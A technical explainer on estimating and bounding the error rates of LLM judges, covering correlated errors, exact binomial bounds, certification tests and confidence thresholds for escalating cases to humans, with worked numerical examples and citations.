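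In another of Spencer's examples, researchers asked 954 university graduates, using three wordings, whether they had ever received a D or F. University records showed that the first wording missed 26% of those who had, but the latent class model estimated 2%. Graduates who forgot or concealed a bad grade probably did so under more than one wording, and the model counted their consistent answers as correct. Spencer gives conditions under which latent class models can understate error rates but never overstate them. Roughly, the models define their classes by whatever makes the verdicts agree, so the verdicts match those classes better than they match the truth.

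*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) found the same bias when judges graded answers repeatedly. Seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged 250 human-labelled answers ten times each, under three prompts. A latent class model that treated the ten runs as independent gave 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate that missed the rate computed from the human labels in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset. It also underestimated the sum of the two error rates every time, typically by 31 percentage points. The judges tended to repeat their verdicts, right or wrong, and a latent class model that assumes independence can fit such consistency only by estimating that the judges are nearly perfect.

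### What verdicts alone can establish

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) proved in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if the judges' errors can depend on each other in any way, the share of right answers could be anywhere from 0 to 1, whatever verdicts the judges give.

Write P(u) for the share of answers that receive a particular pattern of verdicts u, such as "accept, accept, reject". It is a mixture of the pattern's shares among right and wrong answers:

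P(u) = p × P(u | right) + (1 − p) × P(u | wrong).

For the proof, suppose that every pattern is equally common among right and wrong answers, so both conditional shares equal P(u). Then

p × P(u) + (1 − p) × P(u) = P(u)

for every p from 0 to 1, and any base rate reproduces the data exactly. Adding judges, runs or answers doesn't change this. A method that always returns an interval, and whose intervals contain the true base rate at least 95% of the time in all such cases, must sometimes return the entire range from 0 to 1. With verdicts that are unrelated to the truth, it must do so at least 90% of the time.

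Narrowing the range requires a minimum for how accurate the judges are, and that minimum has to come from outside the verdicts. It isn't enough to assume that right answers get at least as many approvals as wrong ones, because the two could still be equal. One could argue that nobody would use judges whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth, so right answers must get strictly more approvals, but this hardly helps because the difference could be tiny.

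Given this limitation, *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) computes every set of error rates that is logically consistent with the judges' answers, rather than a single estimate. These include sets with correlated errors.

### What outside calibration adds

Suppose earlier labelled data show that a judge's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b. (In earlier formulas, a and b were the error rates themselves.) Let w be the judge's approval share on a new, unlabelled batch. Since the judge accepts at least a share a of the right answers, w is at least p × a. The judge also accepts at most all of the right answers and a share 1 − b of the wrong ones, so w is at most p + (1 − p)(1 − b). Solving both inequalities for p gives

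(w + b − 1) / b ≤ p ≤ w / a,

with any limit below 0 or above 1 replaced by 0 or 1.

In the running example, w is 0.65. If calibration has established only the minimums a = 0.9 and b = 0.7, the share of right answers is at least 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.50 and at most 0.65 / 0.9 = 0.72. The true share, 0.60, is within this range. On the harder batch, where the judge approves 27.5% of answers, the same minimums give a range from 0 to 31%, and the true share is 10%.

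Chen and colleagues proved that these limits are the tightest possible for accept-or-reject verdicts if nothing else is known. The limits are wide because the judge might be better than the minimums. Even when the minimums equal the judge's exact rates, 0.95 and 0.80, the range is 56% to 68%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 60% because it treats those rates as exact.

A minimum for the accuracy of approvals also gives a minimum for the accuracy of all the answers. If the judge approves 65% of answers and at least 85% of those approvals are right, then at least 0.85 × 0.65, or 55%, of all the answers are right.

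Each judge yields its own range for the true share, which must lie within all of the ranges, however correlated the judges are. Chen and colleagues applied this to 1,000 chatbot responses, 65% of which experts had rated toxic, using GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 as the judges.

| Information used | Range for the toxic share |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's verdicts | 49.7% to 70.7% |
| All three judges' verdicts, kept separate | 49.7% to 70.7% |
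| Number of "toxic" votes per response | 34.8% to 73.1% |
| Separate verdicts, allowing for sampling error in the calibration | 46.8% to 74.4% |

Adding the two weaker judges didn't narrow GPT-4's range. Recording only the number of votes nearly doubled the range's width, because the count mixed GPT-4's verdicts with less accurate ones. Storing every judge's verdict, not just the totals, avoids this problem. The three judges were also unanimously wrong on 14% of the toxic responses and 4% of the harmless ones.

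### Putting another assumption in place of independence

Researchers who want a narrower answer can model the dependence between judges. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) do this in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, using a model from physics. Each judge has a tendency to accept, and each pair of judges has a coupling, a number that raises or lowers the chance that both approve. The tendencies and couplings can differ between right and wrong answers.

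Couplings keep the model from counting the same evidence twice. In the running example, an answer that the judge approves has an 88% chance of being right. If a second judge copies the first, its approval adds no information, but a method that assumes the judges are independent raises the estimate to 97%. On three real tasks with six judges, the coupled model did better than the classical methods.

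This model assumes that pairwise couplings capture all the dependence between judges, rather than assuming independence. It also needs enough judges to estimate its unknowns. With three judges, the most flexible version has 13 unknowns (a base rate, six tendencies and six couplings), but the verdicts supply only seven numbers.

Zhang and Martinez assume instead that each answer has its own chance of being accepted, drawn from a beta distribution as in Han's theory, with the same correlation for right and wrong answers. Their method also requires a positive J and, in general, at least five runs per answer. On the dataset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its 95% intervals contained the true false acceptance rate in 19 of 21 cases, but they were 53 percentage points wide on average, so they barely narrowed down the rate. In simulations with a correlation of 0.75, the method still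 underestimated the sum of the error rates by at least 10 percentage points when the true sum was 25%. The blind-spot example would also violate the main assumption, that the correlation is the same for right and wrong answers, because the correlation between two judges' verdicts is 0.88 among wrong answers and zero among right ones.

The choice of dependence model affects the estimated error rates, and the verdicts alone rarely show which model is right. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that estimates for medical tests can be biased if the assumed dependence is wrong, and that the right model is usually hard to identify. According to a summary by the National Institutes of Health, their follow-up work found that reference labels for even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the choice of model.

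*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combines a few labels with many unlabelled items to estimate how several classifiers' confidence scores are jointly distributed within each class. The method resembles Dawid and Skene's, except that the labelled items keep their known labels and the distributions can take almost any shape. With 20 labels and 1,000 unlabelled items, its accuracy estimates were off by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 3.4 for the closest competitor. Its error was 5.6 times smaller than that of an estimate from the labels alone when there were 20 labels, but only 1.6 times smaller when there were 100.

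This approach doesn't need independent errors, but it assumes that the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same population. It works best when the scores separate the classes clearly. A shared blind spot could still make its estimates wrong, because wrong answers in the blind spot score like right ones. A random sample of 20 answers from the blind-spot example would include fewer than two of the 80 convincing wrong answers on average, and none 19% of the time. Even if the sample included one or two, the hundreds of unlabelled answers could easily outweigh those labels.

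Expert labels can reveal more errors if experts label answers on which the judges agree. In the blind-spot example, all three judges approve about 583 answers, and 12% of these are wrong, although the model that assumes independence predicts almost none. Experts who checked a random 50 of these answers would find about six wrong ones, and the chance of finding none would be about 0.2%.

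## Upper bounds from calibration data

Labelled answers can also give an upper bound on a judge's false acceptance rate, meaning the highest rate that is plausible given the data. Suppose one judge accepts none of 20 wrong answers and another accepts 1 of 300. The first has the lower estimated rate, 0% against 0.33%. But a judge that accepts 10% of wrong answers would still have a 12% chance of rejecting all 20 (0.9^20). At 95% confidence, the first judge's rate is below 13.9% and the second's is below 1.6%. These upper bounds are safer to rely on than the estimates when underestimating the rate would cause harm.

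### The exact binomial bound

Suppose a calibration set contains n wrong answers, drawn independently from the kind the judge will face, and the judge accepts x of them. If the true false acceptance rate is a, the probability of seeing x or fewer acceptances is

P(x or fewer) = Σ C(n, k) × a^k × (1 − a)^(n − k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, x,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. This probability falls as a rises. The 95% upper bound is the value of a at which it equals 5%, because any higher rate would produce so few acceptances less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call it the Clopper–Pearson bound. For 20 acceptances among 100 wrong answers, it is 27.7%.

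The bound is too low only if the number of acceptances falls among the lowest 5% of outcomes for the true rate, which happens at most 5% of the time. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* uses this argument to bound the error rate among the verdicts a judge is confident enough to give.

Software can compute the Clopper–Pearson bound as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) used this bound to decide which AI-written solutions to accept without further checking. Two newer kinds of bound did no better in any of 21 combinations of model and confidence score. This agrees with theory, since the bound's underlying binomial test is the most powerful test of its kind for a simple count.

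### When the judge accepts nothing

With no acceptances, the sum has a single term, (1 − a)^n. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Wrong answers tested, none accepted | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |

If a judge approves none of the n wrong answers it is tested on, the 95% upper bound on its false-approval rate is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. A bound below 1% takes at least 299 wrong answers, and one below 0.1% takes 2,995. Drug regulators use this rule for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that a drug may still be able to cause a side effect that did not appear in a trial. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* prefers an exact formula because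 it works at any confidence level. At 99% confidence, for example, 300 wrong answers with no approvals give a bound of 1.5%.

Some software reports a two-sided interval, which splits the permitted 5% chance of error between the lower and upper limits. For 300 clean results, this raises the upper limit at 95% confidence from the one-sided bound of 1.0% to 1.2%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-sided interval to the chance that a model gives a harmful response.

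If the judge accepts one wrong answer, getting the bound below 1% takes a sample of 473 wrong answers, and if it accepts two, it takes 628. Starting with 299 and adding 174 more if the judge accepts one breaks the guarantee, because a judge with a true rate of exactly 1% would pass this two-stage test 7.6% of the time. The tester should fix the sample size in advance or use a sequential method, such as the one in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), which remains valid whenever the tester stops.

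Testing several judges and reporting the best bound also breaks the guarantee. With ten judges, dividing the permitted 5% chance that the bound is wrong by ten restores the guarantee but raises the bound for 300 clean results to 1.8%. Choosing a confidence threshold on the data used to compute the bound causes the same problem.

A test with no observed errors also does little to distinguish between error rates far below its upper bound. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a test of 520 prompts that produces no harmful output. That result is about 14 times as likely if the harm rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%. The same arithmetic applies to a judge that accepts none of 520 wrong answers.

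### Normal approximations and Bayesian bounds

A common shortcut treats the measured rate â as normally distributed, which gives the upper bound

â + 1.645 × √(â(1 − â) / n).

The normal approximation gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 26.6% when a judge accepts 20 of 100 wrong answers, close to the exact bound of 27.7%. But when the judge accepts none, the approximation gives a bound of zero, however small the sample. A judge that accepts 1% of wrong answers will accept none in a sample of 100 about 37% of the time, so the bound will be below the true rate at least that often.

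The shortcut also performs poorly on average. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, two-sided 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is approximate, and consider Clopper–Pearson too cautious. Acceptances come in whole numbers, so the chance of error usually can't be exactly 5%, and Clopper–Pearson keeps it at or below that level. If a judge's true rate is 1.5%, the Clopper–Pearson bound from 300 wrong answers is too low only 1.1% of the time. The Wilson bound is tighter, but its chance of error can exceed 5%. When a judge accepts none of 300 wrong answers, the Wilson bound is 0.89%, yet a judge with a true rate of 0.9% would accept none of them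 6.6% of the time. Clopper–Pearson is the better choice for someone who needs the bound to hold at least 95% of the time.

A Bayesian bound starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the user's beliefs about the rate before the test. If the prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x + 1. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound uses the same distribution with one fewer rejected answer, so the two bounds are nearly equal. For 20 acceptances among 100, the Bayesian bound is 27.5%.

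The Bayesian calculation lets us say more directly that, given the prior and the data, there is a 95% probability that this judge's rate is below the bound. The 95% in a Clopper–Pearson bound describes how often bounds calculated this way would hold over repeated samples. A prior can also include earlier evidence. If the judge has already rejected all of 100 wrong answers, rejecting another 200 gives the same bound as rejecting 300 in a single test. This assumes that the earlier answers were like the new ones. If they were easier to judge, the bound may be too low, and the new test may be too small to reveal the problem.

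### Several answers to the same problem

These calculations treat each wrong answer as independent evidence. Suppose the 300 wrong answers are ten attempts at each of 30 problems. If the judge misinterprets one problem, it may accept all ten wrong answers to it.

In an extreme case, a judge accepts every wrong answer to 5% of problems and none to the rest, so its false acceptance rate is 5%. A random set of 30 problems has a 21% chance of including none of the problems where the judge fails, and the judge will then reject all 300 wrong answers in the set. The formula would put its false acceptance rate below 1%, when the true rate is 5%.

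Counting each problem, rather than each answer, as one observation avoids this. If the judge accepts no wrong answers on any of the 30 problems, the upper bound on the share of problems where it accepts at least one of ten wrong answers is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 10%. The average false acceptance rate can't be higher than that share, so the bound applies to it too, however strongly the verdicts within a problem are correlated.

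Another option is to pick one answer per problem at random, as Balaji did with models that had written two to four solutions to each problem. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) likewise calibrates detectors of AI-written text on whole documents, because passages from one document are not independent.

If verdicts on two wrong answers to the same problem have a correlation of φ, the earlier formula for the effective number of votes implies that the 300 answers carry about as much information as 300 / (1 + 9φ) independent ones. Even a φ of 0.1 reduces the effective number to 158, and a φ of 0.5 reduces it to 55. A clean test gives no estimate of φ, because the judge's verdicts don't vary. Clustered standard errors, a standard correction for grouped data, are zero for the same reason. Bowyer and colleagues found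 that they also gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples where the results did vary.

Some of the tests described earlier have very few problems. The olympiad-grading study with planted errors used 48 solutions to six problems. Even if a judge had rejected at least one flawed solution to each problem and accepted none, counting problems rather than solutions would give an upper bound of 39% on how often it accepts flawed solutions to new problems.

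### Bounding the wrong share of approvals

People who use approved answers need an upper bound on the share that are wrong. The simplest way to get one is to have experts label a random sample of approvals, then compute the exact binomial bound from the number they find wrong. In the running example, about 12% of approvals are wrong. If experts labelled 200 approvals and found 25 wrong, the 95% upper bound would be 17%.

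The other route combines bounds on the component rates. Let s be the judge's approval share and p the base rate. The judge rejects a share 1 − a of the wrong answers, and these can't outnumber all its rejections, so

(1 − p) × (1 − a) ≤ 1 − s.

The share of all answers that are both wrong and approved is (1 − p) × a, which is therefore at most a(1 − s) / (1 − a). Dividing by s gives

wrong share of approvals ≤ [a / (1 − a)] × [(1 − s) / s].

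With the running example's exact rates, the right-hand side is 0.25 × 0.35 / 0.65, or 13.5%, slightly above the true 12.3%. The gap comes from the few right answers that the judge rejects.

In practice, the calculation needs an upper bound on a and a lower bound on s. If each bound is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, the union bound guarantees that both are correct at least 95% of the time, even if their errors tend to occur together.

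The table compares the routes for the running example. The experts label 200 answers in each case. The last two rows also use the judge's verdicts on 1,000 unlabelled answers, which put s above 62%.

| What the experts label | What they find | Bound on the wrong share |
|---|---|---|
| 200 approvals | 25 are wrong | 17% |
| 200 wrong answers | The judge accepted 40 | 22% |
| 200 answers of any kind | The judge accepted 16 of the 80 wrong ones | 27% |

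Labelling approvals gives the tightest bound for the current batch. Even with the 200 answers in the last row, directly counting the 16 wrong answers among the 130 approvals would give a bound of 18%.

The component route is more useful when one set of labels is used for many batches. On the harder batch, where the judge approves 27.5% of answers, the formula with the exact rates gives 66%, close to the true share of 65.5%. As with the Rogan–Gladen correction, the old labels remain usable as long as the false acceptance rate has not risen above the value used.

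Which route needs fewer labels can also depend on how hard it is to find wrong answers. Suppose a generator is right 95% of the time, and a judge accepts almost no wrong answers but rejects 5% of the right ones. Showing directly that less than 1% of approvals are wrong would take 299 labelled approvals, all of them correct answers. With 10,000 unlabelled verdicts, the component route would need only about 45 wrong answers, all rejected, because the judge approves 90% of all answers and so only a small share of them can be wrong. But unless a representative collection of wrong answers already exists, finding those 45 would mean labelling about 900 answers.

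### Bounding joint acceptance by several judges

A user who requires approval from two judges needs a bound on how often both accept the same wrong answer. In the earlier example, each judge accepts 80 of 400 wrong answers, and both accept the same 41.

| Method | 95% upper bound on joint acceptance | Assumption about shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the two judges' bounds | 5.6% | The judges err independently |
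| Use the smaller single-judge bound | 24.3% | None |
| Count the answers that both accept | 13.1% | None |

Multiplying gives the lowest figure, but it is not a valid upper bound here because it is below the 10% of wrong answers that both judges accepted.

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often two agents both fail, using 18,000 two-agent tasks scored by fixed rules. Two copies of mistral-small-24b both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Replacing one copy with a different model made the failures less strongly associated, but choosing that model from another developer made no significant further difference. The agents did tasks in sequence rather than judging answers, so the 90% figure may not apply to judges.

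The second method works because the share of wrong answers that both judges accept can't exceed the share that either accepts. The 24.3% bound uses 97.5% confidence for each judge, to allow for choosing the smaller bound after seeing the data. This method works even if the two judges were tested on separate samples of wrong answers. But adding another judge can lower the bound only if that judge has a lower false acceptance rate than the others, so the method doesn't account for judges catching different errors.

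Counting joint acceptances does give that credit. It treats the panel as one judge, as the earlier count did for repeated checks, so every member must grade the same wrong answers. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend counting this way whenever the complete system can be tested.

When only some combinations of judges have been run together, the upper bound is the worst case over every joint distribution that fits the measured rates. For example, three judges can't all accept a wrong answer more often than any two of them both do, so data on pairs can tighten the bound for a larger panel. Fitting a particular model of the correlations is riskier, because more data will not correct a wrong model.

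### Certifying a model with an imperfect judge

Feng and colleagues use a judge to certify that a generator's failure rate, the share of its answers that are wrong, is below a limit L. Their test assumes that the failure rate is at least L, and certifies the generator only if the judge rejects too few answers for that assumption to be plausible. The test is meant to have at most a 5% chance of certifying a generator whose failure rate is L or higher.

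The limit has to be converted into a rejection share because the judge makes mistakes. If exactly a share L of answers were wrong, the judge would on average reject

r = b + J × L,

where b is its false rejection rate and J is Youden's J. The test estimates a and b from a calibration set with m₀ wrong and m₁ right answers, then counts rejections among N unlabelled answers. It certifies the generator if the rejection share is below

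r − 1.645 × √[r(1 − r)/N + L² × a(1 − a)/m₀ + (1 − L)² × b(1 − b)/m₁].

As in the variance formula for the Rogan–Gladen correction, the three terms cover chance in the unlabelled verdicts and uncertainty about a and b.

Suppose the limit is 30%. Experts label 20 answers wrong and 80 right, and the judge accepts 4 of the wrong ones and rejects 4 of the right ones. These error rates match the running example, so r is 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.30, or 27.5%. With 10,000 unlabelled answers, the threshold is 22.2%, so the generator passes if the judge rejects 20% of them. About 70% of the variance comes from having only 20 wrong answers in the calibration set, and almost none comes from the unlabelled answers.

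The judge's 10,000 verdicts add little here. The lowest limit that this test could certify with them is 26.6%, while the 20 wrong answers among the 100 expert labels already give an exact upper bound of 27.7% on their own. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, the same verdicts could certify a limit of 20.9%. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "Oracle Gap" and prove that known rates always do better when the unlabelled set is large. More labels narrow the gap, as do reliable limits on the judge's error rates, the approach that Shen and colleagues developed further.

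In large samples, the judge-based test is more likely than human labels alone to certify a good generator if

J² > [L² × a(1 − a)/R + (1 − L)² × b(1 − b)/(1 − R)] / [R(1 − R)],

where R is the true failure rate. In this example, J² is 0.56 and the right-hand side is 0.63, so the judge narrowly misses the requirement. A judge that accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 2% of right ones would easily meet it, with 0.77 against 0.33. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe responses, the test outperformed human labels only when the judge was good enough. Versions of prediction-powered inference usually did better still. Feng and colleagues accept that loss because their test reports the judge's error rates explicitly, which helps users choose a judge.

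The paper's theorem limits the chance of false certification to 5% plus terms that shrink in proportion to 1/√N, 1/√m₀ and 1/√m₁. It doesn't give the sizes of these terms, so it doesn't guarantee any particular error rate for a given sample. The number 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, and the proof relies on the estimates being approximately normal. The guarantee is therefore asymptotic (it holds in the limit of large samples), although the paper describes it as a finite-sample guarantee.

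The approximation can fail badly when the calibration set contains few wrong answers. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one. A generator fails exactly 10% of the time, so it should not pass a test that requires a failure rate below 10%. If the calibration set has 5 wrong and 45 right answers, the judge has a 33% chance (0.8^5) of catching all five wrong ones. Both estimated error rates and their variance terms are then zero, so the test sets the threshold at 9.5%, as it would for a perfect judge. The judge rejects only about 8% of the generator's answers, so the generator almost always passes in these cases. The chance of false certification is therefore about 33% instead of 5%.

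An example in the paper's appendix has the same feature. The judge caught all three errors among 25 labelled items and raised no false alarms, so the formula assigned no uncertainty to either rate. But when a judge has missed none of three errors, the exact upper bound on its false acceptance rate is 63%. The test happened to reach the right decision in that case.

Feng and colleagues note that normal approximations may lose precision when calibration sets are extremely small or failures are rare, and suggest using Clopper–Pearson bounds instead. One such bound follows from the inequality used above for the wrong share of approvals, which implies that the failure rate is at most (1 − s) / (1 − a). In the example with 100 labels, the judge accepted 4 of 20 wrong answers, which gives an upper bound of 44% on a, and the 10,000 verdicts put the rejection share, 1 − s, below 20.8%. Together, these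 limit the failure rate to 37% at 95% confidence, without a normal approximation. The expert labels alone give a tighter upper bound of 27.7%.

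## Setting a confidence threshold that limits wrong approvals

If the upper bound on the wrong share of approvals is too high, one remedy is to accept an approval only when the judge's confidence reaches a threshold, and to send the other cases to a stronger judge or a human. Coverage is the share of cases that the judge settles on its own.

In the running example, a threshold of 0.9 keeps 500 of the 650 approvals (77% coverage) and lowers the share that are wrong from 12% to 6%. The other 150 approvals, 50 of them wrong, go to a reviewer. If the reviewer made no mistakes, 600 approvals would remain and 5% would be wrong. If the reviewer approved 10 of the 50 wrong answers, 6.6% of all approvals would be wrong, so a limit on the error rate among the judge's own approvals does not automatically apply to the whole system.

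Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and usually also lowers the share of approvals that are wrong. Users therefore want the lowest threshold that keeps this share within a chosen limit.

### Five thresholds, one calibration set

Suppose experts label 300 approvals by another judge, and the user wants at most 10% of the approvals that meet the confidence threshold to be wrong. The last column gives the probability of finding as few wrong approvals as the experts did if the true share were exactly 10%. The exact 95% bound from the previous section is below 10% whenever this probability is below 5%.

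| Threshold | Approvals that stand | Coverage | Wrong | Observed wrong share | Chance of so few if the true share were 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 33% | 2 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 150 | 50% | 8 | 5.3% | 3.1% |
| 0.85 | 180 | 60% | 12 | 6.7% | 8.0% |
| 0.80 | 210 | 70% | 13 | 6.2% | 3.6% |
| 0.75 | 240 | 80% | 22 | 9.2% | 38% |

A user who relied on the observed share alone would pick 0.75 and have no protection against an unlucky sample. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) takes this approach. It picks a threshold on a validation sample, reports the resulting accuracy, and states that it offers no finite-sample bound on the error rate.

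A more careful user might pick 0.80, the lowest threshold that passes the 5% test, but could still be misled by luck after running five tests and keeping the most convenient result. If the true share were just above 10% at every threshold, each test would have a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 25%. It would usually be lower, because the same approvals count toward several thresholds. Luck may well explain the result at 0.80, since only one of the 30 approvals between 0.80 and 0.85 was wrong, compared with four of the 30 just above 0.85.

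*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats choosing a threshold as a multiple-testing problem and describes two fixes. One, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% by the number of thresholds, so each threshold must pass its test at the 1% level. Only the 0.95 threshold does, which leaves coverage at 33%.

The other repair tests the thresholds in a fixed order, each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. Starting from the strictest, 0.95 and 0.90 pass and 0.85 fails. The user gets 0.90, with a coverage of 50%, and must ignore the good result at 0.80. The 5% doesn't have to be divided among the tests because the procedure can accept a threshold whose true wrong share exceeds 10% only if the first such threshold in the order passes, which happens at most 5% of the time.

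Any order is valid if the user chooses it without looking at the calibration data, but a bad order can waste the data. With a 10% limit, a first threshold that left fewer than 29 approvals would fail even if none were wrong, and the search would end immediately.

A third option is to choose the threshold on one set of labels and test it once on another. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) does this for models that can decline to answer questions. This avoids having to correct for the search over thresholds, but splitting the labels leaves fewer for each step.

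### What different guarantees promise

The procedures above give a high-probability guarantee. At least 95% of calibration sets will lead to a threshold that meets the limit, or to no threshold at all. Conformal risk control, a popular alternative, usually guarantees only that the limit is met on average over calibration sets. If half of all calibration sets led to a wrong share of 5% and the other half to 15%, the average would meet a 10% limit, but a user has only one calibration set, and it might be one that leads to 15%.

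The two approaches can also limit different quantities. Conformal risk control in its basic form limits the share of all submitted answers that are both wrong and approved. With n calibration answers, k of them wrong and approved at a given threshold, it picks the lowest threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit.

In the running example, at a threshold of 0.9, the left side is 31 / 1,001, or 3.1%. But 6% of the approvals are wrong, because the judge approves only half the answers at that threshold. The gap can be much larger. If a judge approved just 50 of 1,000 answers and 30 of those were wrong, wrong approvals would still be 3% of all answers, but 60% of the approvals would be wrong.

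The basic theorem doesn't extend to the share of approvals that are wrong. Lin and Dong (2026) explain in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* that the theorem requires that raising the threshold never increase the loss on any single item. Raising the threshold can remove a wrong approval, which lowers the share, or a right one, which raises it. Lin and Dong offer a substitute whose guarantee holds only in the limit of large calibration sets. With the error rate among accepted answers capped at 15%, they measured average error rates of 14.3% and 13.8% on two question-answering datasets, while keeping 46% and 59% of the answers.

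### Escalating to a stronger judge

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduced an escalation method for model judges that pick the better of two answers. A cheap judge goes first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the comparison goes to a stronger judge, and if the last judge's confidence is also too low, the method gives no verdict. The method limits how often its verdicts disagree with the majority of human annotators.

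Each judge gets its own threshold from a fixed-order test. With three judges and a permitted failure probability of 10%, each test gets a third of that. The second judge is calibrated only on the cases the first one passed on to it, since it will judge only those. The combined error rate is a weighted average of the judges' error rates, so if each judge's rate is within the limit, the combined rate is too.

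The method also needs a useful confidence score. Jung and colleagues showed the judge examples of individual annotators' preferences, had it predict the verdict once for each annotator, and averaged the probabilities. This reduced GPT-4-turbo's expected calibration error on one benchmark from 0.217 to 0.095.

In 1,000 random splits of a dataset of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the results were:

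| Method | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold chosen by observed agreement | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three judges with fixed-order tests | 55.7% | 90.8% |

A threshold chosen by observed agreement failed about half the time, as expected when an estimate is about as likely to be too high as too low. The tests nearly doubled the success rate and reduced coverage by two points, although the comparison also changes the number of judges. On chatbot conversations with a target of 80%, the three-judge system covered 78% of cases at about a fifth of the cost of using GPT-4 on all of them. These models are now old, but the statistical method does not depend on them.

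Sending the remaining cases to a human may not settle them. Jung and colleagues collected several human opinions on each conversation and found that the judges tended to be unsure where people disagreed. On average, 90% of annotators sided with the majority on cases the system had judged, compared with 82% on cases where it had abstained.

### A judge that searches when unsure

When a judge is uncertain, more information may settle the case. In August 2026, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* described a judge of factual answers with two modes. The judge first gives a verdict from memory. If that verdict is too uncertain, the system searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks again. If the second verdict is also too uncertain, the system leaves the case for human review. Each mode has its own threshold, but the error limit applies to the kept verdicts from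 both modes together. The error bound is the one *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) used to decide which of a model's answers to keep.

The experiments tested four small open models as judges, with target error rates from 5% to 25%. Average error rates were at or below the target in every configuration. The table gives the results for a 20% target when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers. Calibration used half of the 2,000 questions in each dataset.

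| Dataset | Error rate with search | Coverage without search | Coverage with search | With search, after correcting for threshold choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 16% | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| NQ-Open | 18% | 7% | 82% | 5% |
| PopQA | 12% | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 18% | 5% | 74% | 30% |

The last column matters because the main results have the flaw described above. The system tries every pair of thresholds that occurs in the calibration data and keeps the pair with the highest coverage, so a bound for a single pair doesn't guarantee the result. With 1,000 calibration answers there can be a million pairs, and the corrected version divides the permitted 5% by the number of pairs. This correction reduces coverage on NQ-Open from 82% to 5%. With a 10% target, corrected coverage is 1% or less on all four datasets.

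This correction is much stricter than necessary, because neighbouring pairs of thresholds accept almost the same answers. A grid of ten values per threshold, fixed in advance, would require dividing by only 100. The uncorrected thresholds also kept average errors below the target in the tests, but someone who needs the stated guarantee can't rely on the uncorrected coverage figures.

Search may also contribute less than the table suggests. In a control test, the judge received the second prompt without search results. Coverage on HotpotQA still rose from 5% to 57%, compared with 74% with search results, so the new prompt apparently accounted for much of the gain. Asking the judge whether its first verdict was correct raised coverage to only 7%.

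The 20% limit covers wrong rejections as well as wrong approvals, so a judge can meet it even when most of its approvals are wrong. On the harder batch, the judge in the running example has an overall error rate of 18.5% and would meet the limit at full coverage, although 65% of its approvals are wrong. A user who cares about wrong approvals should calibrate on approvals alone.

### When no threshold can meet the limit

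Some limits are out of reach at any useful coverage. In June 2026, Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gave a minimum for how many cases a system must set aside. Let μ be the wrong share before any filtering and α the limit, with μ above α. If the system keeps a share c of the cases, at most a share αc of all cases can be both kept and wrong. The cases set aside can add at most 1 − c, even if every one of them is wrong. So μ ≤ αc + (1 − c), which rearranges to

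share set aside ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

In the running example, 12.3% of approvals are wrong. Meeting a 5% limit requires setting aside at least 50 approvals (7.7%), which would leave 30 wrong approvals among 600 if all 50 were wrong. On the harder batch, where 180 of 275 approvals are wrong, the minimum is 175 approvals (64%).

A system reaches this minimum only if every approval it sets aside is wrong, which requires a confidence score that ranks enough of the wrong approvals below all the right ones. Real scores rank some right approvals below wrong ones, so the system has to set aside some right approvals too. If the score doesn't help tell wrong approvals from right ones, the share of wrong approvals is the same at every threshold. The system can then guarantee the limit only by setting aside every approval, even with more labelled calibration data.

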